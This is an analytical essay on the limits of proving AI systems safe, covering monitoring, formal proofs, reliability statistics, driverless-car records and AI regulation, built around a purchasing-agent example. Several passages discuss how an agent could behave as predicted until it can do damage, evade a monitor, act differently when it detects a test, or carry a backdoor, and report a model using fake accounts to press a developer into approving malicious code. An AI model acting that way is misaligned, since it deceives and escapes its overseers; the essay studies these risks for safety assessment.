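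In the model of the steel store, each week's gap $x_{t+1}$ between the stock and its target is half the previous gap $x_t$ plus a disturbance $d_t$ of at most 1 tonne in either direction. Each week the monitor calculates $d_t=x_{t+1}-0.5\,x_t$ from the stock records and raises an alarm if the result is outside −1 to 1. After an alarm, the company switches to express orders, which cost more but close the entire gap every week.

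Suppose the gap starts within 2 tonnes. We have already proved that it stays there until the first alarm. If the disturbance that triggers the alarm is at most 2 tonnes, the gap that week is at most $1+2=3$ tonnes, which is still safe. From then on, the express orders cancel the old gap, so the new gap equals the latest disturbance. The store is therefore safe for ever if no disturbance exceeds 2 tonnes, compared with a limit of 1.5 tonnes without the monitor and the express orders.

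This assumption is weaker, but it can still fail. If the gap is 2 tonnes and a disturbance of 2.1 tonnes arrives in the same direction, the gap becomes 3.1 tonnes, and the alarm sounds in the same week that the store leaves its safe range.

The monitor also depends on accurate measurements. If each stock count can be wrong by up to 0.1 tonnes, the calculated disturbance can be wrong by up to 0.15 tonnes, so the alarm has to sound at 0.85 tonnes to catch every disturbance above 1 tonne. This will cause some false alarms, and staff who get used to them may switch the monitor off.

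When a safety guarantee depends on a condition, monitoring can check whether that condition still holds. Hatfield-Dodds remarks that monitoring for anomalies is an excellent idea but would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. That is fair criticism of anyone who promises safety without conditions.

### A wrong model that fits the data

Some errors in a model have no visible effect until the harm occurs. Suppose the company buys from two suppliers so that one can cover for the other, and the model treats their failures as independent, but both get their steel from the same mill. For ten years every delivery is within the bound. Then the mill burns down, neither supplier delivers, and the stock falls by 5 tonnes in a week.

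No monitor of the stock records could have given a reliable warning. Suppose the records would have looked the same until the fire if the suppliers really had been independent. Then a monitor with a 90% chance of sounding an alarm before the fire would have had the same chance of sounding a false alarm over that period with independent suppliers. Better statistics can't help, because the records contain no information about whether the suppliers are independent.

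The company needs other information, such as where each supplier gets its steel, and someone has to think to ask for it.

An adversary can create this situation deliberately. A model with one of the hidden backdoors described earlier behaves normally until someone supplies the trigger. An agent that knows what the monitor measures could also behave as predicted until it has an opportunity to do serious damage. Monitoring is therefore much better at detecting gradual changes in the world than at detecting an adversary who waits to act.

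It also doesn't help with a bad specification. Stock records can show that a prediction about stock was wrong, but not that the company was wrong to choose 3 tonnes as the safe limit.

They also do not show whether the people responsible are still doing their jobs. Dietterich warns that the biggest threat to a system is often budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover in the organisation that maintains it. His slides, *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025), describe safety as a design that is never finished, which people maintain by detecting anomalies and near misses.

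### Guarantees that expire

Another remedy is to certify the system for a short period and require a new certificate before it can continue. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system whose certificate expires should shut down or enter a safe mode. If a certificate lasts three months, a model of steel prices only has to be right for those three months, and the company can update it at each renewal.

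Ammann describes a version of the Simplex design in which the proof covers only the next two steps. If the verifier can't show that the system will stay within reach of the backup controller for that long, the backup takes over.

A series of short proofs can then cover an endless run by induction. Each period starts in a state from which the backup works, and ends either in another such state or with the backup in control. But the induction needs a proof that the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely, and the assumptions of that proof must hold forever. The purchasing agent's backup is easy because the agent can stop buying. A power grid can't stop without causing harm, so its operators need a backup that works for as long as the grid does.

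Renewal by itself also doesn't prevent small risks from accumulating. If each quarter brings an independent 1% chance that an assumption fails unnoticed, the chance of getting through ten years without such a failure is about 67%. Renewals improve these odds only if each one uses new evidence to reduce the risk.

### Proofs written by machines

Verification used to require so much expert labour that people disagreed about whether it was practical beyond a few expensive, life-critical projects, as Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023) noted in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*. AI has greatly reduced that labour. A presentation by the Lean project (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and proved the result correct. Anthropic has since produced a complete formal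 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

When proofs take little work to produce, the company could require a new one every time it changes the payment service. It could also extend the proofs to the database and other code that it previously had to trust without proof.

The proofs still cover only the code and properties they were written for. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports a test of the verified compression library with more than 105 million automatically generated runs. The test found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. It also found a way to crash the library's unverified archive reader. The errors found in CompCert 15 years earlier were also outside what had been proved.

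The error in the runtime was an integer overflow. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24+n$ bytes of memory, but it computed that sum as a 64-bit integer, which wraps around to zero after $2^{64}-1$. A request for $2^{64}-1$ bytes therefore reserved only 23, and the program could write far beyond them. A 156-byte file was enough to trigger the error.

Machine-written proofs also make us rely more on the proof checker, because nobody will read 13 million lines. In July 2026 someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. According to Openwall (2026), Lean's kernel, the small program that checks its proofs, accepted it, and so did a separately written checker. Three days later, a researcher traced the false proof to a bug in the kernel. Using several checkers helps, but they can make the same mistake.

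Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a different failure. Lean's mathematical definition of one text operation gave an empty result, while the compiled code returned the whole text. A proof that used both could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The false proof relied on an extra assumption that the compiled code is correct, which Lean included in its list of the proof's assumptions, so the kernel was not at fault. A company that checked only whether Lean accepted the proof would have accepted it too. Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days.

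Someone also still has to read the theorem to check that it requires what they want. One of the main theorems about the compression library is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. A pair of programs that left all data unchanged would also satisfy it, without compressing anything. Ammann suggests using AI to find such gaps by generating surprising examples that a specification allows. People would then have to decide which ones to accept.

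## How much can testing and past operation establish?

When no proof is available, as with the choice of suppliers, the company has to rely on the purchasing agent's record. If the agent has placed 3,000 orders without a serious mistake, we can work out what this implies about the next 3,000 and about an endless run.

### The rule of three

If the agent fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of no failure in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. This equals 5% when

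$$\lambda n=\ln 20\approx 3 .$$

By the rule of three, $n$ hours without a failure bound the failure rate at about $3/n$ per hour with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a failure-free run that long would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The rule also works for orders, so 3,000 orders without a failure bound the rate at about 1 in 1,000.

That is less reassuring than it sounds. At a rate of $3/n$, the chance of getting through another $n$ hours is only 5%.

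Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an often-quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies being tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

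A million copies of an AI agent would accumulate three billion hours of operation in about four months. But running more copies doesn't expose them to events that haven't happened yet. If steel prices collapse once a decade, four months without a collapse provide no evidence about how the copies would respond to one.

The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the company notices only a fraction $d$ of them, the bound rises to $3/(dn)$. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

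### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian approach, which starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates it on the evidence. Suppose the company begins in ignorance and treats all rates as equally plausible. After $n$ failure-free hours, the chance of at least $t$ more is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(n+t)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda n}\,d\lambda}=\frac{n}{n+t}.$$

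For $t=n$ this is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of lasting another year. As $t$ grows, the chance approaches zero. If the company starts from ignorance, no finite record can give it any confidence that the agent will never fail.

An assessor who starts with a stronger belief in the system's reliability can conclude more from the same test, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which the system must have an even chance of lasting a million hours and the test lasts only a thousand. To conclude that the system meets the requirement, the assessor essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

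Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first and the rest take longer to find. After 40 failures in tests of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

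### Combining a record with other evidence

The company may have other reasons to trust the payment service, such as a proof about most of its code. Suppose these reasons make the company 50% confident that the service has no fault, so that $\lambda=0$. It may not know how to divide the other 50% among the positive failure rates. Conservative Bayesian methods choose the division that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

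Let $\theta$ be the initial confidence that there is no fault. The worst case puts all the remaining probability on a single rate, so the chance of $t$ more failure-free hours after $n$ is at least

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\;\frac{\theta+(1-\theta)e^{-\lambda(n+t)}}{\theta+(1-\theta)e^{-\lambda n}} .$$

The table compares this lower bound with the result from ignorance.

| Further period without failure | Starting from ignorance | At least, if 50% confident of no fault | At least, if 90% confident of no fault |
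|---|---|---|---|
| As long again | 50% | 83% | 97% |
| Ten times as long | 9% | 60% | 93% |
| For ever | 0% | 50% | 90% |

The record strengthens the guarantees for the first two periods but not the guarantee for ever. In the worst case, any fault causes failures so rarely that a clean record was almost certain whether or not the fault existed. A lasting guarantee therefore depends entirely on the initial reasons for believing that there is no fault. Nobody has good reasons to believe this of a large language model, and with $\theta=0$ the worst-case bound is zero for every period.

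A suitable design can let an assessor conclude more from the same evidence. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that the architecture can reduce the assessor's calculation to simple arithmetic. Suppose the agent proposes an order above its limit once in 1,000 orders, and the company is 99% confident that the payment service has no fault. If a fault in the service wouldn't make such proposals more likely, the chance that any given order breaks the limit is at most $0.001\times0.01$, or 1 in 100,000. The chance that the limit is ever broken is at most 1%, because a service with no fault always enforces it.

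Multiplying the failure rates of two complex systems is much harder to justify. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote once a second, each wrong once in a million votes. If their errors are independent, the chance of a wrong majority within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 100, and showing that joint errors are rare enough would again take an impractical amount of testing.

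### What driverless cars have demonstrated

Driverless cars have one of the largest records of any AI system that acts in the physical world. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much driving it would take to compare such cars with American drivers, who were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, matching that rate with 95% confidence takes

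$$\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a death. Estimating the cars' own death rate to within 20% takes far more. The count of deaths varies by about $1.96\sqrt N$ around an average of $N$, so $N$ has to be about 96. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles.

By September 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Even if none had been in a fatal crash, that would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's lower figure. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

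The evidence about injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's calculation that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. Chance variation in the 185 would change the reduction by only about three percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the reduction. A bigger uncertainty is whether the figure for human drivers describes the same kind of driving.

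An independent study of about 50 million miles also found a large advantage for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

This is good evidence that the cars were in fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been on the same roads. Extending it to future versions of the software requires another assumption. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a system less reliable by any amount, and that a long run without failures seems to be the only way to gain high confidence in a fix. If a new version has driven 10 million miles without a death, its own record only bounds the death rate at 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

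The company could argue that its earlier updates were all safe. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of argument too. Starting from ignorance, after $n$ successes in $n$ attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After 50 safe updates, there is still about a 2% chance that the next one is unsafe, and only an even chance that the next 51 are all safe. The number of miles driven doesn't affect these estimates.

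New roads cause a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers couldn't use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another, because they had no way to measure how demanding an environment was. The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that the overall figure was a poor guide to Austin. An average over many cities can hide a bad result in one of them, and it provides even less evidence about a city where the cars have never driven.

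### Systems that behave differently when tested

A car doesn't usually drive more carefully because someone is counting its crashes. A language model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies what an evaluator can conclude about such a system from its behaviour alone. The main theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes the system in only a finite set of possible interactions.
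- The system can respond to cues that are more common in tests than in real use, or the reverse.
- Two possible systems behave identically in every interaction the test covers, whatever cues the test contains, but differently in others.

No test of this kind can tell the two systems apart. The probability of any test record depends on the evaluator's inputs, the cues, and the system's responses to both. These all have the same probabilities for both systems, so every possible record is equally likely under either. Repeating the same test therefore doesn't help.

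The third assumption nearly contains the conclusion, so it matters most whether that assumption is realistic. Using only ordinary supervised training, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, to comply when a prompt contained an explicit sign of evaluation and to behave differently without one. This shows that such models can exist, but not that developers often produce them by accident.

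Santos-Grueiro doesn't present the theorem as a universal impossibility result. An evaluator might rule out the second system by examining a model's internal workings, if researchers learn to interpret them reliably. The theorem also concerns identifying a system's behaviour everywhere, which is more than a company needs to estimate a failure rate.

The same paper limits how much behaviour can change between testing and real use. Let $I$ be the information that the cues carry about whether the system is being tested, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats), with tests and real use equally likely beforehand. The probability of any action can then differ between the two by at most

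$$\sqrt{2I}.$$

If the cues carry no information, $I$ is zero and tests give a fair sample of real behaviour, so the rule of three applies as usual.

In one of Santos-Grueiro's illustrations, an agent must cross a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have visible guardrails, but only half the real ones do. An agent that relies on the guardrails passes every test, so the rule of three bounds its failure rate on layouts like these at 0.3%. If it always falls in without guardrails, its real failure rate is 50%. The guardrails carry about 0.22 nats of information about whether a layout is a test, so the formula allows the test and real failure rates to differ by up to 66 percentage points.

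Suppose one real order in 1,000 contains a kind of bank reference that never appears in tests. The agent could pass any number of tests and still mishandle every one of those orders, even though that reference carries, on average, only about 0.00035 nats of information about whether an order is real or a test. The hidden backdoors described earlier are an extreme case of this problem.

Records of real operation avoid the problem of artificial tests, but future orders may still differ from past ones. Ten years of small orders would not show how an agent behaves once the company trusts it with large ones.

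XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they did so because of better training or because they were aware of the test. The good results alone can't settle that disagreement.

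### A finding of low risk and its limits

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. One of its arguments is that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, ten good models in a row would still leave a one in twelve chance that the next is bad. Anthropic also acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

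METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

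This conclusion doesn't extend to stronger models. If a model is safe because it can't carry out a catastrophic plan, a successor capable of doing so needs a different safety argument, based on its aims or on safeguards that work against it. METR found those parts of Anthropic's case least convincing.

The limit on capabilities may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the risk of losing control of AI is hard to bound confidently even over months, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine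 human control.

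## What can regulators demand when they ask for proof of safety?

Regulators already approve medical software, aircraft parts and other products that change after approval. They approve one version and decide in advance which later changes need another review, without demanding proof that the product will never do harm.

### How existing rules treat systems that change

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places many of its duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit. The provider has to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, no outside body repeats the assessment. Risk management has to be a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. The remaining risk has to be acceptable but doesn't have to be zero.

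A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This means a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A system may keep learning without a new assessment if the provider specified the changes "at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and documented them. The provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased outputs. After the sale, the provider must collect performance data for as long as the system is in use, and report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days.

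The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. That rule is easy to apply, but a modification can use little computing power and still have a large effect on the model's behavior. Santos-Grueiro's fine-tuning, which made a small model behave differently when its input contained signs of a test, would have needed only a tiny fraction of the threshold.

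In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022 the law has allowed an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts, and we can write one for the steel store:

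- **Description of modifications.** Retraining may change the fraction of the gap that the agent closes each week to any value between 1/3 and 5/3.
- **Modification protocol.** Before each release, the company measures this fraction on a fixed set of cases and rejects any version outside the interval.
- **Impact assessment.** For every value in the interval, the stock stays within 3 tonnes of its target, provided that no weekly disturbance exceeds 1 tonne.

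Plans for real devices rest mostly on test data instead of a proof, so they have the same error rates as any other approval gate. The law blocks one route to the "bio-creep" described earlier. Many devices get clearance by comparison with an older device. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under that plan, so small losses can't build up unnoticed from one product to the next.

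Aviation regulators are stricter about systems that learn in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI separates "learned" systems, whose training has ended, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval. An aircraft maker can retrain a model on the ground, but the new version needs its own approval.

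All these regulators freeze a version, approve it, and re-examine any change outside an agreed range. This is like a proof by induction in which the regulator checks each step. But the checks are imperfect, so the risk of a missed fault adds up over many updates. The rules require regulators to judge each update against a standard, but set no limit on the total risk across all updates.

### What the proposals for frontier AI require

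By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). None is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations carrying out the evaluations. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff had called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. OpenAI advocated a similar requirement, licensing for powerful models, in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

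The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet standards set by the government. Hashim and colleagues report that the regulator could also require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Most of this would not start for 18 months. In the sponsors' announcement (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), Representative Celeste Maloy describes the standard informally, saying companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use.

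Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The earlier text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, is still useful because it defines what would count as safe enough. A developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of each. The earlier text requires neither a proof nor a particular failure rate.

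That text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition would not cover 1,000 injuries spread across 100 separate incidents of ten injuries each.

The text accounts well for evidence going out of date. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed evaluator, who would report at least every six months. If new information, new abilities or changes to a model lead the evaluator to conclude that an earlier favourable finding "is no longer valid", another report is due within seven days. An evaluator can also lose its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete.

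The definition of a changed model is weaker. A "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a developer *deploys* a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This is nearly circular, because the term is supposed to help determine which changes need scrutiny. It also doesn't clearly cover retraining a model and then deploying it as before, which is the most important change for the purchasing agent. The regulator would have had 180 days to write more precise criteria. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a related House draft used the same term to determine when a developer must publish a new transparency report.

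### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive?

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would also cover fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the model, and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company couldn't escape it by retraining. It would bind the developer, its successors and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them, but it might not bind strangers who had already downloaded published weights.

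A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding on the facts at that time. If the developer requested a hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest certificates that expire, after which the system stops until someone produces new evidence that it is safe. An expiring stop order has the opposite default, because the system starts again unless someone produces new evidence that it is dangerous. If the evidence never settles the matter, the system therefore stays on, whereas it would stay off under expiring certificates.

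Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would put a heavier burden on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators if payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

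In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) adds that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not also tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim does approve of the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", and the company's head of federal affairs later said the passage overriding state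 laws would be revised.

Both texts allow emergency action only for imminent risks, a limit poorly suited to risks that accumulate. A court might never call a steady 1% annual chance of catastrophe imminent, even though it adds up to almost 10% over ten years.

Congress has considered other powers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that in September senators were negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

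The White House is relying on voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September. Hashim and colleagues report that frontier developers have until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. According to Reuters, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before those standards exist.

The most demanding condition comes from outside government. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last at least until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

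### What could satisfy each kind of demand

People use "proof of safety" for demands that require very different evidence.

| Demand | Example | What could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| The system never breaks a named limit | The agent's payments stay within its budget | A proof about a component outside the system that enforces the limit, with checks on the assumptions |
| Failures are rare enough | A driverless car injures fewer people than human drivers do | A long enough record of the same version in the same conditions |
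| The remaining risk is acceptable | The benefits of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk | A safety case that independent experts can challenge |
| The system never does any harm | An AI company proves that its model is safe for all time | Nothing |

Only a proof about a specific limit can cover all future time, and someone has to keep its assumptions true. Some of the proposed powers over AI development could set limits of this kind. For example, a regulator could cap the computing power that a company uses for training, and software in the data centre could enforce the cap. A proof that the company stays under the cap would hold only if the regulator knew about every data centre the company uses.

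A bound on the growth of *capabilities* is harder to enforce. Developers can measure a capability only after training has produced it, and their tests may miss some. A developer can test at intervals during training and stop when a score passes a threshold, but the guarantee then depends on how much the model can improve between tests and on how good the tests are.

Only part of "meaningful human oversight" can be proved. A gate can ensure that no change to the training code takes effect without a person's approval, and a proof can show that this holds for any length of deployment. But if the person has to approve 1,000 changes a day, the approvals mean little. A regulator could limit how many changes each person approves, but would still have to judge whether the reviewers understood them.

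A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. It can combine proofs about some components with test results, operating records and expert judgement. The benefit test in the July FRONTIER Act and a duty of care both seem to call for this kind of argument. But experts can disagree about whether a safety case succeeds, so a law that relies on safety cases also has to specify who decides and what happens if they can't decide.

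Regulators cannot get proof that an AI system is harmless in general, because nobody can write a specification that covers every kind of harm or a world model that stays accurate forever.

The condition in the superintelligence statement could fit either of the last two rows. Scientists can agree without a proof that a technology is safe. For example, engineers broadly agree that airliners are safe enough, although some still crash. If "safely" means that the risk is acceptably low, evidence could one day produce the required consensus, but if it means that nothing can ever go wrong, the prohibition would be permanent.

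### Should the law require what nobody can show?

If no evidence could satisfy a condition for releasing a model, the condition has the same effect as a ban. Opponents can reasonably say that its supporters should argue for a ban openly. Legislators would then have to debate which systems the ban covers, how long it lasts, what it costs and how to stop other countries from ignoring it. An impossible condition also forces the regulator either to refuse everyone or to quietly apply a weaker condition that companies have no way of knowing.

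More modest rules can also run into this difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods "that do not yet exist". The institute describes the blueprint as a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites, although it reads as a list of duties.

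But a legislature might sensibly prohibit an activity until a method for checking its safety exists, provided that someone could recognise the method. The superintelligence statement meets the demand for openness because it uses the word "prohibition". A law requiring proof that a system stays within a named limit is not a ban, because a company can redesign its system to make the proof possible, as the purchasing company did with its payment service.

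The opposing argument is that whoever creates a grave hazard should bear the burden of showing that it is under control, however hard that is. If nobody can show it, the public has a reason to refuse the risk. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" that the government sets. (A standard is enforceable only if someone can tell whether a company has met it, so this request also excludes proof of general harmlessness.)

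The size of the possible harm supports this side. The test in the July FRONTIER Act weighs a model's benefits against its risk. If a model would bring $10 billion in benefits but might cause a $10 trillion catastrophe, the benefits outweigh the risk only if the chance of catastrophe is below 0.1%. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 3,000 comparable models that caused no catastrophe to show this from its record alone. A balancing test can therefore be almost as hard to meet as a demand for proof.

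The same test can also be too lenient. Suppose every new model has a 0.05% chance of causing this catastrophe, so every model passes. After 1,000 models, the chance that at least one has caused it is about 39%. That risk may be acceptable if society can recover and the benefits keep adding up. If the loss is permanent, a law that applies the test to each model separately would never stop the series, however high the total risk became. The law would need a limit on total risk, shared among all developers.

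Strict liability requires no proof of safety in advance, but it makes developers pay for the harm their models cause, even if they took care. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues in a summary of its model bill that this gives developers a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release. The bill would let injured people sue for up to six years after they discover an injury, which helps when faults stay hidden for a long time. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the incentive weakens for the largest disasters, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

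Demanding proof can also misdirect regulators' attention, even when companies can supply it. If the law rewards proofs, companies will prove what is easy to prove, such as that the agent stays within its spending limit. Officials with limited time may then examine that proof closely and neglect the agent's choice of suppliers because no proof covers it.

This objection is stronger against treating a proof as a general licence than against requiring proofs for specific dangers, because that requirement can change how companies build systems. A company that has to prove its agent can't exceed a spending limit will probably take away the agent's bank password, which makes the system safer than any test of the agent would. Regulators could ask for a proof wherever the harm has to pass through a channel that a simple component can control, such as a payment, a valve or an order to a DNA synthesis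 machine. For everything else, they could require a safety case and state in the law whether the system runs or stops when the case is inconclusive.

### A clause that a company could meet

A regulator, insurer or customer could hold the purchasing company to the following clause.

1. **Property.** In any calendar month, the orders that the payment service approves for all copies and versions of the agent total at most $1,000, including taxes and charges. The service pays only for approved orders, once each, and never more than the approved amount.
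2. **Assumptions.** The bank accepts payment instructions only from the service. The database never loses a completed entry. The service's clock shows the correct month.
3. **Trusted base.** This consists of the service, its database, clock and computer, the program that checked the proof, the bank's payment system, and the two administrators who can change any of the company's own components.
4. **Permitted changes.** The company may retrain, copy or replace the agent without notice, as long as the agent has no access to anything in item 3 except to submit orders. A change to the service requires a new proof before use. Any other change to the trusted base requires an inspection.
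5. **Expiry.** The certificate lasts twelve months. To renew it, the company tests the database's recovery from a power failure, compares the year's bank statements with the service's records, and hires outsiders to try to make a payment that bypasses the service.
6. **Duty to stop.** The company compares the bank's records with the service's every day. If they disagree, if any other assumption fails or if the certificate expires, the service approves no more orders until the finance director has established the cause and the certificate is valid again.

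The proof is the same induction as before, except that the total resets to zero each month. So after ten years the service has paid out at most $120,000, whatever agents the company has used. The clock is on the list because anyone who could move it forward by a month would get a new budget.

The property limits only what the company pays, so an agent that signs a contract by e-mail may still leave the company owing much more. To close this gap, the company could tell its suppliers that only orders approved by the service bind it. Whether that notice is effective is a legal question that no proof about the software can settle.

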